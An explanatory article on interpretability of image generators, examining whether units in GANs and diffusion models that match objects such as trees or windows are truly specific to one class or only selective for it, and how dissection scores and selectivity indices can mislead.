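# Testing whether units in image generators are specific to one object class or only selective for it

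## What it means for a unit to be selective or specific

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, sometimes together with a label or a written prompt, into a picture. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of many parallel channels, or units. Some units are active mainly where the generator draws one kind of object, such as a tree, a door or a lamp shade. A unit that is active mainly for trees may help draw only trees, or it may also help, to a lesser extent, to draw grass or hedges.

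The difference matters when someone tries to remove a concept from a generator by switching off the units that produce it. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) identified 23 "concept neurons" linked to Van Gogh in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. Deactivating them removed his painting style but also damaged unrelated pictures, including those of a "Realistic Man".

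### How a generator makes an image

Two designs dominate the research on this question. One is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator produces pictures, the discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs, and training pushes the generator towards pictures that pass for real. The generator is given no labels for objects such as trees. After training, it works alone and makes each picture in a single pass. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a generator that turns a list of 512 random numbers, through 15 layers, into a kitchen scene of 256 by 256 pixels. The early layers work on a coarse grid, starting at 4 by 4 positions, and later layers refine it until the last one outputs the red, green and blue values.

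A unit in such a layer is a convolutional filter, a small pattern of learned weights that the network applies at every position of the grid. It outputs one number per position, and the grid of these numbers is the unit's activation map. In the layer that Bau and colleagues call layer4, each of the 512 units has an 8 by 8 map, and each number in it corresponds roughly to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the finished picture. Enlarging the map and laying it over the picture shows which part of the scene the unit was active for.

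A text-to-image diffusion model is trained to remove random noise that has been mixed into real images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little on each of many passes through the network, guided by the prompt every time. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps per picture. A unit in that model produces a new activation map at each step, and it may behave differently in early steps than in late ones.

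Work on diffusion models often studies things other than units. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists methods that tie a concept to single weights, to neurons in the layers that combine text and image information, to modules of the text encoder or to whole blocks of layers. Other methods use sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions in a layer's activations that an auxiliary network learns by reconstructing each activation from a few of them. The question of whether something is specific or merely selective applies in the same form to all of these.

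### The unit acts before the object exists

In a network that classifies photographs, a "tree unit" reacts to a tree that is already in the photograph. A generator's units are active before there is any image, so, as Bau and colleagues point out, unit 381 of the kitchen generator cannot be detecting lamp shades when it is active on them. When a paper on generators reports that a unit "responds to trees", the phrase means that the unit is active where the generator will draw a tree.

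*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) splits the generator in two at the layer under study. The layers up to that point turn the random input z into a block of activations, r = h(z), and the remaining layers turn those activations into the picture, x = f(r). Since r is the only input to f, it must contain the information about every object in the picture, including any trees. The open question is whether the information about trees is in a few identifiable units or spread over all of them.

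An active unit does not guarantee that the object will appear, because the later layers, f, still process the unit's output. When Bau and colleagues forced a set of door units on, doors appeared on buildings but not in the sky or on trees, where something in the later layers suppressed them.

In a diffusion model, the first activations also come before any object is visible. Tinaz and colleagues used activations from the first step to predict fairly well where the prompt's objects would appear, although the model's estimate of the final image showed nothing recognisable at that point. But from the second step on, the network's input is a partly denoised image, so a unit may be responding to a half-formed tree and helping to draw it at the same time.

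### Selective, specific and shared

A unit is selective for a class if it is more active for that class than for others, or if altering it changes that class more than others. It is specific to a class if, among all the classes tested, it is active for or affects only that one. A shared unit contributes to several classes. Every specific unit is selective, but a selective unit may also be shared, and most of the trouble comes from papers that show a unit is selective and then call it specific.

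Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, and one study shows how much the choice of comparison can change the count. Engell and McCarthy (2014), in *Face, eye, and body selective responses in fusiform gyrus and adjacent cortex*, recorded from 1,536 electrodes in 12 epilepsy patients who were looking at faces, isolated eyes, headless bodies and flowers. They counted a site as selective for faces, for example, if its response to faces passed a minimum size and was at least twice its response to flowers. To count as specific, the site had to pass the same test against all the other categories. In the same recordings, 69 sites were selective but only 17 were specific: 13 to eyes, 3 to faces and 1 to bodies.

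The definitions above each contain an "or" because "a tree unit" can describe either which classes the unit is active for or which classes change when someone alters it. Observing the unit only shows when it is active. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on the insides of language models often treats this kind of observation as evidence of causation. In its running example, activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be read off the layer, but not that the layer produces it, since something earlier may cause both the activations and the refusal.

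In a generator, too, a unit's activity can differ from its effect. A unit could be active wherever trees appear but have no influence on them, because later layers don't use its output. Another could be mildly active all over the picture, so that its map matches no class, yet turning it off might damage only the trees. Published work does not always distinguish activity from effect. Bau and colleagues (2020) use "most tree-specific" for the units whose active area best matches the area of the trees, measured by intersection over union (the overlap of the two areas divided by their combined area). By the definitions given here, such a unit is a good candidate for tree-selective, but its effect on anything else is still unknown.

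### Necessity and sufficiency

The two basic ways to alter a unit are ablation, which switches it off, usually by setting its activations to zero, and insertion, which forces it to a high activation at chosen positions. A unit is necessary for an object if ablation makes the object disappear, and sufficient if insertion makes the object appear.

The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" have a long history in genetics. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, explain that a gene is necessary for a process if the process stops when the gene loses its function, and sufficient if a gain of function causes the process to occur in excess, or at a time or place where it normally does not. A gene can be necessary but not sufficient if the process needs several genes in combination, and sufficient but not necessary if other genes do the same job. The kitchen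 generator shows signs of this kind of redundancy. Its unit 314 matches windows well, but the generator sometimes draws large windows while the unit is inactive.

Some definitions of "sufficient" are stricter than others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, requires the behaviour to occur when only the component in question is active. For a generator, that would mean drawing a tree with every other unit in the layer switched off. Insertion is a much weaker test because all the other units keep operating as before. The result depends on them, as shown by the fact that inserted doors appear on walls and never in the sky. Grace Lindsay writes in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, "Sufficiency is always a conditional claim". Necessity is conditional too,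 since a model may use a feature and still manage without it if a second pathway does the same work. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that both terms hold only relative to the interventions and contexts that have been tested.

Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, object that the phrase comes from formal logic and misleads outside it. They would replace it with "indispensable" and "inducing". Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, not as a definition of the gene. The phrase is best read this way for units too.

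Ablation alone also can't distinguish a part that controls an outcome from one that is only required for it, as Anderson and Sternberg illustrate with a car. The car won't move without gasoline or without an accelerator, but pressing the accelerator makes it go faster, while filling a half-full tank does not. Similarly, a unit whose ablation removes trees might cause a tree to appear at that spot, or it might supply something that any detailed object needs.

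A unit can be both necessary and sufficient for a class without being specific to it, because those conditions concern only the unit's effect on that class, while specificity also depends on its effects on other classes. The philosopher James Woodward (2009) connects specificity in causation with how closely a relation approaches the ideal of one cause for one effect, and a test on a single effect cannot measure that. *GAN Dissection* looks for a set of units that a class mainly depends on, with the class insensitive to all other units. The same set could meet that condition equally well for trees and for grass.

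Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured the gap in language models. For each of six tasks in five models, they located the circuit, the set of components that matters most to the task, and ablated it. For most tasks, this did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. They then ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. When circuits consisted of whole blocks and attention heads, the main building blocks of these models, and one of the two search methods had picked them, a task lost on average only 0.7 percentage points more accuracy from the loss of its own circuit than from the loss of another task's. These circuits therefore mattered about as much to the other tasks as to their own. Circuits made of single neurons inside the blocks, which are much smaller components, were considerably more specific.

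### One unit or a set of units

Most interventions in the GAN studies switch a set of units, often 20 of the 512 in a layer, because Bau and colleagues found in 2018 that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. The result then applies to the set, and not necessarily to each unit in it. Anderson and Sternberg raise the same issue for experiments on populations of nerve cells, where the cells whose silencing stops a behaviour may not be the cells whose activation starts it, even if both belong to the same population. They suggest the wording "necessary and also sufficient, as a population".

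Testing whether a set of units is specific does not show whether each unit in it is. If ablating 20 tree units also removes some of the grass, one unit may be responsible while the other 19 affect only trees. Conversely, if one unit adds grass and another reduces it, their effects can cancel, so ablating the set leaves the grass unchanged even though neither unit is specific.

### An invented example

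Suppose a generator draws churchyards. A segmentation model, a separate network that labels each pixel with an object class, measures how much of each picture is tree, grass, building and sky. Two of the generator's units, P and Q, are most active on trees. The numbers are made up.

| Invented example | Unit P | Unit Q |
|---|---|---|
| Most active on | trees | trees |
| Trees after ablation | down by half | down by half |
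| Grass after ablation | unchanged | down by a third |
| Buildings and sky after ablation | unchanged | unchanged |

("Unchanged" here sets aside whatever comes into view where a tree used to stand.)

A researcher cannot tell P from Q by looking only at activations, or by ablating each unit and counting only the trees. The two differ in how much grass their ablation removes. Among the four classes, P is specific to trees in its effects. Q is selective for trees, because ablating it removes a larger share of them than of the grass, but it is a shared unit, so switching it off to remove trees would also remove some grass. Neither unit is strictly necessary for trees, since half of them survive either ablation, and the table includes no insertion tests, so sufficiency is untested. Showing that trees and grass depend on different units would also require a unit whose ablation removes grass and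 spares trees, which together with P would make a double dissociation.

Whether P counts as specific depends on the list of classes. If hedges are added to the list, P may turn out to remove them too. Adding classes can therefore show that P is not specific, but it can never make Q count as specific. Using coarser classes can, since Q would count as specific to vegetation if the segmentation model had one class for all vegetation. Even the long lists used in real studies leave things out. The segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 covers 335 object classes, 1,452 object parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. In 2018, working with a similar list, they found a unit in a living-room generator that was consistently active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. The list had no label for such bars, so the method could not confidently match the unit to anything.

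## Evidence from activations: matching units to the objects drawn

Researchers can lay a unit's activation map over the finished picture and measure how closely the active area matches the outline of an object, such as a tree or a sofa. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced this measurement for networks that classify photographs, using a collection of images in which people had already marked the objects. Generated pictures have no such annotations, so when Bau and colleagues extended the method to GANs in 2018, they used a segmentation model to mark the objects.

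### The procedure

Dissecting one layer of a generator takes six steps:

1. Generate a sample of pictures and record every unit's activation map for each one. The 2018 scores come from samples of 1,000 pictures.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture, filling in the values between the original positions by interpolation.
3. Choose a threshold and count the unit as active at every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds it. This turns the map into a mask, with a yes or a no for each pixel.
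4. Run the segmentation model on the picture to get a similar mask for every class.
5. Compare the unit's mask with each class's mask and compute the intersection over union (IoU).
6. Label the unit with the class that has the highest IoU, provided that it passes a cut-off.

For a unit u and a class c, the score is

IoU(u, c) = |A ∩ S| / |A ∪ S|

where A is the set of pixels at which u is active and S is the set of pixels that the segmentation model assigns to c. Both pixel counts, the overlap and the combined area, run over the whole sample before the division, so a picture full of trees influences the score more than a picture with one small tree.

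IoU is a strict measure. If the two regions each have an area of 1 and half of each lies inside the other, the overlap is 0.5 and the union is 1.5, so the IoU is only 0.33. A score of 0.3 can therefore reflect substantial overlap.

The cut-offs are much lower than that. In 2018 Bau and colleagues counted a match if the IoU was above 0.05 and the two masks agreed on more than 75% of all pixels. The second condition helps with large classes, where unrelated masks can overlap a lot by chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover 30% of the pixels have an IoU of about 0.18, but they agree on only 58%. The IoU condition is needed for small classes, because a unit that is never active still agrees with a class covering 5% of the picture on 95% of the pixels.

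Bau and colleagues required only an IoU above 0.04 in the work on classifiers, and used the same cut-off again in 2020. If a unit's active area and the class area are the same size, the unit can reach 0.04 with less than 8% of its active area on the class. The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls this cut-off surprisingly low and objects that the 2017 paper gives no reason for it. However, 0.04 is well above chance for small areas, since two unrelated masks that each cover 1% of the pixels have an IoU of about 0.005. Bau and colleagues also found that changing the cut-off altered the number of matching units but kept the ranking of the networks stable. That is reassuring for comparisons between networks, which were their main purpose, but it doesn't help with a claim about what one particular unit serves.

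### Two ways to set the threshold

The 2018 method picks a separate threshold for every pair of unit and class. For each possible threshold t, it computes the information quality ratio:

I(A; S) / H(A, S)

The mutual information I measures how much the unit's mask reveals about where the class is. The joint entropy H measures the total uncertainty in the two masks together. The ratio I/H is 0 if the masks are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other exactly. A very high threshold leaves only a few active pixels, and a very low one makes the unit active nearly everywhere. In both cases the mask reveals little about where the class is. The method uses the threshold that gives the highest ratio. Bau and colleagues chose the threshold on a separate set of pictures so that they did not tune and measure the score on the same data.

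In 2020 Bau and colleagues used a simpler rule. They counted a unit as active wherever its value was in the top 1% of its values over all positions and pictures, so each unit had the same threshold for every class.

This choice affects what we can learn about specificity from the results. We can measure what shares of a unit's active area lie on trees and on grass only if the unit has one threshold. Setting a threshold for each pair of unit and class gives the unit one active area when it is compared with trees and another when it is compared with grass, so there is no single area to divide.

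The top-1% rule has a different drawback, which is that it limits the IoU a unit can reach for a large class. A unit that is active at 1% of the pixels can't cover a class that fills 10% of them, so its IoU for that class can't exceed 0.1, even if it is active nowhere else. For a class that fills a fraction p of the pixels, where p is more than 0.01, the highest possible IoU is 0.01/p. A class that fills more than a quarter of the pixels therefore can't pass the cut-off of 0.04. The rule favours small classes and parts of objects. For example, a unit that is active somewhere on the left side of a sofa scores higher for "left half of sofa" than for "sofa". The rule also makes scores from 2018 and 2020 not comparable.

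Either kind of threshold discards the strength of the activation, because a pixel just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether this matters by comparing 18 ways of scoring how well a label describes a unit. They first ran two sanity checks, one that removes the label from a random half of the pixels or pictures that carry it, and one that adds the label to random others until twice as many carry it. A sound score should fall in both cases. IoU fell for about 94% of the units in the first check and nearly all of them in the second, and was one of only five scores to pass.

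Oikarinen and colleagues then used units whose function is already known, such as those in the last layer of a classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, IoU reached 0.81 and ordinary correlation, which uses the full range of activations, reached 0.88. They suggest that IoU loses useful information by thresholding activations, and that no single threshold suits all units. IoU is still a reasonable way to choose among labels, but finding the best label doesn't establish that it is the only one that fits.

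### An example with pixel counts

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a researcher dissects two units, M and N, in a generator of churchyards. The sample contains 100,000 pixels, and each unit has the same threshold for every class. M is active at 10,000 pixels and N at 3,350.

| Invented example | Trees | Grass | Buildings | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the class | 12,000 | 11,000 | 40,000 | 37,000 |
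| Pixels where M is active | 4,800 | 4,400 | 800 | 0 |
| IoU of M | 0.279 | 0.265 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Pixels where N is active | 3,350 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IoU of N | 0.279 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For M and trees, the union is 10,000 + 12,000 − 4,800 = 17,200 pixels, so the IoU is 4,800 / 17,200 = 0.279. For M and grass, the union is 16,600 pixels and the IoU is 0.265. M gets the label "tree", although its score for grass is almost as high. Grass also passes both of the 2018 conditions, since the masks of M and grass agree on 87.8% of the pixels. If the segmentation model had missed a few hundred tree pixels, M might have been labelled "grass" instead.

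N gets the same label and score as M, but all of its activity is on trees. M's score is reduced because more than half of its active area lies outside the trees, and N's because it covers little more than a quarter of the trees. IoU combines these two shortfalls in one number, though only activity outside the trees bears on whether a unit is specific.

Step 5 computes a score for every class, which provides the information needed to tell M from N, but step 6 discards that information. Bau and colleagues noted in 2017 that one unit might detect several concepts and that they kept only the top-ranked label. A count of "tree units" can therefore include any mixture of units like M and units like N. In their work on Stable Diffusion, Tinaz and colleagues avoid this problem by listing, for each sparse-autoencoder feature, all the objects that overlap sufficiently with its active area, so a reader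 can at least see when a feature has more than one match.

### What dissection found in GANs

The clearest match Bau and colleagues show in 2018 is between tables and unit 65 in layer3 of a dining-room generator, with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit does not simply follow one texture or arrangement of pixels. In a living-room generator, unit 37 of layer4 matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

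Neither unit is the only one that matches its object. Of the 512 units in the same layers, 31 match tables or parts of tables and 65 match sofas. Freiesleben observes something similar in classifiers, where up to 37 units of one network match "airplane". The 65 sofa units might draw different parts or styles of sofa, they might be redundant, or some might mainly draw armchairs and cushions and match sofas slightly better than anything else on the list. The overlap scores are not enough to determine which of these explanations hold.

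The matching units depend on the kind of scene. Generators of kitchens have units for stoves and cabinets, and a generator of conference rooms has separate units for a person's head and body. In a bedroom generator, both the number of matching units and their average IoU rose during training. Giving the GAN's discriminator statistics about a whole batch of pictures increased the number of different objects, parts and materials with a matching unit by more than 40%. Adding pixel-by-pixel rescaling of the activations then increased the number of matching units by 19%.

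Object units are most common in the middle layers. In the living-room generator, the first layer has almost none, apart from two units that tend to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 match objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onwards most matches are with materials, edges and colours. Bau and colleagues found the same pattern in the kitchen generator in 2020. Object units there peak at layer 5, which has 19 units for whole objects, 41 for object parts, one for a material and six for colours.

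The method may contribute to this pattern. In the earliest layers, each position covers a block of 64 by 64 pixels, which is too coarse for a mask to follow the outline of a chair. A unit there could be very important for drawing chairs and still match no object class. The top-1% threshold may also partly explain the large number of part units in the kitchen generator, because it makes small areas easier to match than large ones.

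### The window unit

One of the kitchen units, unit 314, matches parts of windows. Bau and colleagues tested how well it predicts whether a picture contains a large window. They took 800 generated pictures in which windows fill more than 5% of the area, according to the segmentation model, and 800 in which they do not. For each picture they recorded the unit's peak activation, the highest value anywhere in its map.

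The peaks were clearly higher on average in the pictures with large windows. A rule that predicts a large window whenever the peak is above 8.03 was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing on this evenly split sample. The unit therefore carries information about windows, but the rule gets more than one picture in five wrong.

Some of the errors are misses. According to Bau and colleagues, the generator often draws a large window while unit 314 is inactive. Misses are evidence against the unit being necessary for drawing windows, but not against it being specific to them, because a unit that draws only some of the windows in a kitchen may still draw nothing else.

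The opposite errors, where the peak is high but the picture has no large window, are more relevant to specificity. The unit could be active on a small window, which the 5% rule counts as no window, or on something else, such as a glass cabinet door. The accuracy figure does not separate these cases, so a researcher would have to look at what the generator drew at the position of each of these peaks.

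### How the labels compare with people's

In 2018 Bau and colleagues checked the labels for all 512 units in layer4 of the living-room generator against human descriptions. They showed online workers the pictures in which a unit was most active, with the active patches highlighted, and asked them to describe the patches in one or two words. Each unit received five to nine descriptions.

For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The other 311 had no consistent description. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of the 201, and 104 of those labels matched the word people had used. Most of the remaining 50 labels were close to the human one, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". When a second group of workers judged whether each of the 154 labels was accurate, most of them approved 149.

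This is good evidence that the labels describe the units' strongest activity. But the workers saw only the pictures with the highest activations, and a unit's highest activations can be for one class and its slightly lower ones for another. This happened with one of the five rejected labels. The workers called the unit a sofa unit because the highlighted patches in their 20 pictures mostly showed sofas. The method labelled it "ceiling" because the unit was active mainly on ceilings across 1,000 pictures.

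Each label is correct for the pictures it was based on, but either one alone wrongly suggests that the unit has a single class. So a unit can seem specific when people look only at the pictures that activate it most. Oikarinen and colleagues found a related weakness. Raters who see only strongly activating pictures can confirm that the label fits those pictures, but they never see pictures that fit the label and leave the unit inactive. In the sanity check that doubled the number of labelled items, scores from this kind of check did not fall for any unit.

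A near miss like "curtain" for "window" can hide the same problem. The two objects are usually next to each other or overlap in a picture, so a layer4 unit for windows will often be active on curtains because its map is too coarse to separate them. A unit that helps draw both objects would have much the same activations.

### Errors and gaps in the segmentation model

Every IoU in these studies compares a unit with the output of another neural network, a segmentation model that makes many mistakes. Bau and colleagues report that the model's average IoU is only 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These averages cover hundreds of classes, many of them rare, so the model probably does better on common ones such as trees or windows. Even so, part of the gap between a unit's score and 1 may come from the segmentation model's errors.

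These segmentation errors can make a specific unit look shared. Unit N in the invented example is active only on trees. If the segmentation model mislabeled 1,000 of those tree pixels as grass, N would have an IoU of 0.07 with grass, enough to count as a match. The errors can also make a shared unit look specific. If the generator draws hedges and the segmentation model labels them all as trees, a unit active on both will appear to be active only on trees.

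The segmentation model also makes more errors on pictures that don't look like the real photographs it learned from. Bau and colleagues saw this in an older GAN that generates bedrooms. Some of its units were active mainly in distorted pictures, and these units were labelled "sky", "ground" or "building" because the segmentation model found those in the bedrooms. The researchers filtered them out using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones. They computed it for the pictures in which each unit was most active and ignored units that scored 55 or more. This removed the spurious labels, but the right limit varies between generators.

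Dissection can also mislead with a perfect segmentation model, because the model labels only what is visible. When Bau and colleagues switched off tree units in a church generator, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been, as if the generator had already represented what was behind them. A unit that represented a hidden wall would be active on pixels labelled "tree", and dissection would count that as overlap with trees.

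A more basic limit is the list of classes. In the living-room check, 47 of the 201 units that people described consistently had no confident label from dissection, in some cases because the list had no word for what they matched. The list also affects which label a unit gets when several fit partly. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active only on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Its IoU is 0.67 for "dog", 0.33 for "cat" and 1 for "pet". If the list contains "dog" and "cat" but not "pet", the unit is labelled "dog" with a high score.

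A different list of classes leads to a different set of matched units. *Quality Metric Guided Portrait Line Drawing Generation from Unpaired Training Data* (2022) dissects a generator of portrait drawings with a segmentation model made for faces. Of the generator's 5,505 units, 594 match a part of the face with an IoU above 0.05, including one for eyes at 0.41 and one for upper lips at 0.31. A segmentation model with classes only for furniture and buildings could not have identified these as face units. The face model can show whether the eye unit is also active on earrings or buttons only if it has classes for them.

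Newer studies make it easier to extend the list of object classes. Tinaz and colleagues take the classes from the pictures by combining image tagging with a detector that is not restricted to a fixed set of objects. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, studies features in SDXL-Turbo, a fast text-to-image model, using SAM 3, a segmentation model that takes the name of an object as a text prompt. A researcher who suspects that a tree feature is also active for hedges can prompt SAM 3 to find the hedges in the images.

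A longer list of classes helps only if the score treats each class separately. Baker's score takes a feature's share of all activation in the regions of the target object and subtracts its average share in the regions of the other objects, of which there are 19 in the experiments. Suppose a feature accounts for 10% of the activation on horses, 10% on dogs and none on the other 18 objects. If every object has the same number of pictures and the same total activation, the feature's average share on the other 19 objects is about 0.5%, so its score for horses is about 9.5%. A feature with the same share on horses and no activation on anything else would score 10%. The scores are close because averaging over many classes shrinks the effect of the feature's activation on dogs.

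Neither study treats a match as conclusive. Tinaz and colleagues call this kind of analysis correlational and then alter the features. Baker argues that the real test of a feature is whether it can remove the object from a picture or add it to one.

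## Why a high selectivity score does not show specificity

Some older scores for single units have the same weakness as Baker's score, which averages over many other objects. Researchers devised most of them for classifiers, where each photograph has one label and each unit has one activation per photograph (usually the average, if the unit has an activation map). The scores compare a unit's activations for one class, A, with its activations for everything else. A unit that is also active for a second class can score close to the maximum on some of them and poorly on others.

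### The scores and their formulas

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured class selectivity with an index modelled on those used in neuroscience:

index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class with the highest mean, and μ_rest is its mean activation across all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit has the same mean for every class, and 1 if it is active for only one class. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula under the name class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), but takes μ_rest over all other images instead of all other classes.

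Precision is the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to one class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced the measure in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They showed online workers the 60 images that activated a unit most, with only the active regions visible. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and Gale and colleagues take 75% as the criterion for an "object detector".

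The strictest score asks for a complete separation between A and everything else. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, call a unit selective only if its activations for A do not overlap with its activations for anything else. For a unit that is more active for A, their formula comes down to

gap = min(A) − max(not A)

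and the unit passes if the gap is positive, so that even its weakest activation for A is above its strongest for any other input. Psychologists call such a unit localist, or a "grandmother cell", after the idea of a brain cell that is active only when a person sees their grandmother.

The last pair of scores comes from signal detection, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. For a given threshold,

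hit rate = images of A above the threshold / all images of A

false-alarm rate = other images above the threshold / all other images

Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and researchers often report both rates at the threshold where it is highest. Statisticians call 1 minus the false-alarm rate "specificity", but a unit can do well on that measure without being specific in the sense used here. Researchers can also set the threshold just above the unit's strongest activation for any other class and report the hit rate there. This hit rate at perfect precision is 100% for a localist unit.

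### One set of activations, several verdicts

In a made-up example, a classifier has 100 classes with 1,000 photographs each, and one of its units has only four activation levels.

| Invented example: photographs at each level | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 60 | 0 | 540 | 400 |
| Hedges | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| The other 98 classes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98,000 |

The mean for trees is (60 × 10 + 540 × 4) / 1,000 = 2.76, and the mean for hedges is 2.5. The mean across the 99 classes other than trees is 2.5 / 99 = 0.025. The index is therefore (2.76 − 0.025) / (2.76 + 0.025) = 0.98. The 60 most activating photographs all show trees, so the precision is 1.

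| Score for trees | Result |
|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.98 |
| Precision among the top 60 | 1.00 |
| Localist gap | −5 |
| Hit rate at perfect precision | 6% |
| Hit rate at a threshold of 3 | 60% |
| False-alarm rate at a threshold of 3 | 0.5% |
| The same rate for hedges alone | 50% |

By the first two scores, this is a nearly perfect tree unit, but it is inactive for 400 of the 1,000 trees and active for half of the hedges, and the strongest hedge activations exceed those for 94% of the trees. The overall false-alarm rate is also excellent, because the other 98 classes contribute 98,000 photographs and no false alarms. The problem appears only when the rate is computed for hedges separately. The unit is selective for trees, since their mean activation is the highest, but it is clearly a shared unit.

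### What inflates the scores

The index is high in this example because the hedges are one class in 99. The more classes there are, the less a response to a second or third one lowers the index. In a network with 1,000 classes, a unit that is equally active for 51 of them and inactive for the rest has an index of 0.90. Morcos and colleagues caution that the index does not measure all the information in a unit, since a unit with a little information about every class would score low. They also computed mutual information, which counts information about several classes. When they added batch normalisation, a standard method for rescaling activations during training, the units' index fell and their mutual information rose.

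Inactivity can also inflate the index. A unit that is active for only one photograph of a tree, in a class of 1,000, has an index of exactly 1 and a hit rate of 0.1%. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes networks trained with an extra term that rewards or penalises a high index. Precision mostly rose and fell with the index, but in one network the relationship became less consistent when the reward was strong. The paper suggests this may be because a unit can maximise the index by being active very rarely, which does not improve its precision.

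Like any score based on top images, precision ignores how a unit responds to all the other images. The 60 it uses are less than 0.01% of the 721,536 in the AlexNet comparison below. Precision also depends on how common the classes are. If a unit responds to trees and hedges in exactly the same way, and the collection has nine trees for every hedge, on average 54 of the top 60 images will show trees. That gives a precision of 0.9, which makes the unit a "tree detector" by the 75% criterion.

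Oikarinen and colleagues found that how often a concept appeared in the inputs explained most of the failures in their sanity checks. When a concept was present in more than 10% of the inputs, adding false labels lowered every score except the one from the top images, which they call "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. For rarer concepts, several other scores also failed to drop, including plain accuracy, which is dominated by the many inputs that lack the concept and leave the unit inactive. The choice of inputs mattered as much as the formula. Correlation passed both checks on a uniform sample, but when half of the sample came from the top 0.2% of activations, adding false labels lowered it in only about 60% of cases.

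*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) still uses top images. It gives a vision-language model the 20 images that most activate a unit and asks whether the unit responds to one visual feature or is polysemantic (responds to several unrelated ones). The paper also applies this method to diffusion models. It improves on using top images alone by checking how the verdict changes with the number of images and adding a prediction test on held-out images.

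One remedy is to compare the target class with its closest competitor instead of an average. For the invented unit, replacing μ_rest with the mean for hedges reduces the index from 0.98 to 0.05. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, used this kind of comparison to test brain regions, with a model that predicts brain activity from images. For each of 260 concepts, they generated pictures of the concept, pictures of related things, and copies of the original pictures with the concept edited out. To pass, a point in the brain had to respond more to the concept than to the ten related pictures that activated it most, and more than to the edited picture that activated it most. Over 70% of the candidates found by high activation alone failed. The test is strict, because comparing an average with the highest of many responses counts some random variation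 against the candidate. Most of the responses were also predicted rather than measured. Still, the test compares the concept with the kinds of images most likely to activate the same point.

No selectivity formula can account for concepts that were not tested. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which studies networks that process tables of data, divides a unit's score for one concept by the sum of its scores for all tested concepts. The paper notes that the result tends to be higher when fewer concepts are tested, and with only one concept it is always 1. The same doubt applies to the best-known candidate for a grandmother cell in a human brain, a neuron that responded selectively to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. Gale, Martin and Bowers point out that the patient saw only about 100 images, and they cite an estimate that 50 to 150 others would also have activated the neuron.

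One study avoided the problem by using networks small enough to test on every input. Each network learned to sort 500 patterns into 10 classes, and up to about 10% of the units in its middle layer were localist, meaning their activations for one class did not overlap with their activations for the others. So such units occur at least in small networks trained on simple data.

### The comparison on AlexNet

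In 2020 Gale and colleagues applied all of these scores to the same units in AlexNet, an early deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They tested 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers (conv5, fc6 and fc7), using only the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly, and found that none of the units was localist.

The other scores differed widely. Of the 2,239 units tested in fc7, 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Unit 255 in fc7 had a CCMAS of 0.9 and a precision of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies. Its hit rate at perfect precision was 8%, the best result in the network, which means that at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the butterflies did.

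Unit 1199 in fc6 has a precision of 0.98 because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show Monarch butterflies. But the sample has 1,241 images of these butterflies, so a threshold that admits only the top 60 images includes just 5% of them. The activations for butterflies cover the unit's entire range, and the unit is completely inactive for 72 of them. A lower threshold includes more butterflies but also produces many false alarms. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold with the highest informedness (0.82), more than 99% of the images admitted show something else.

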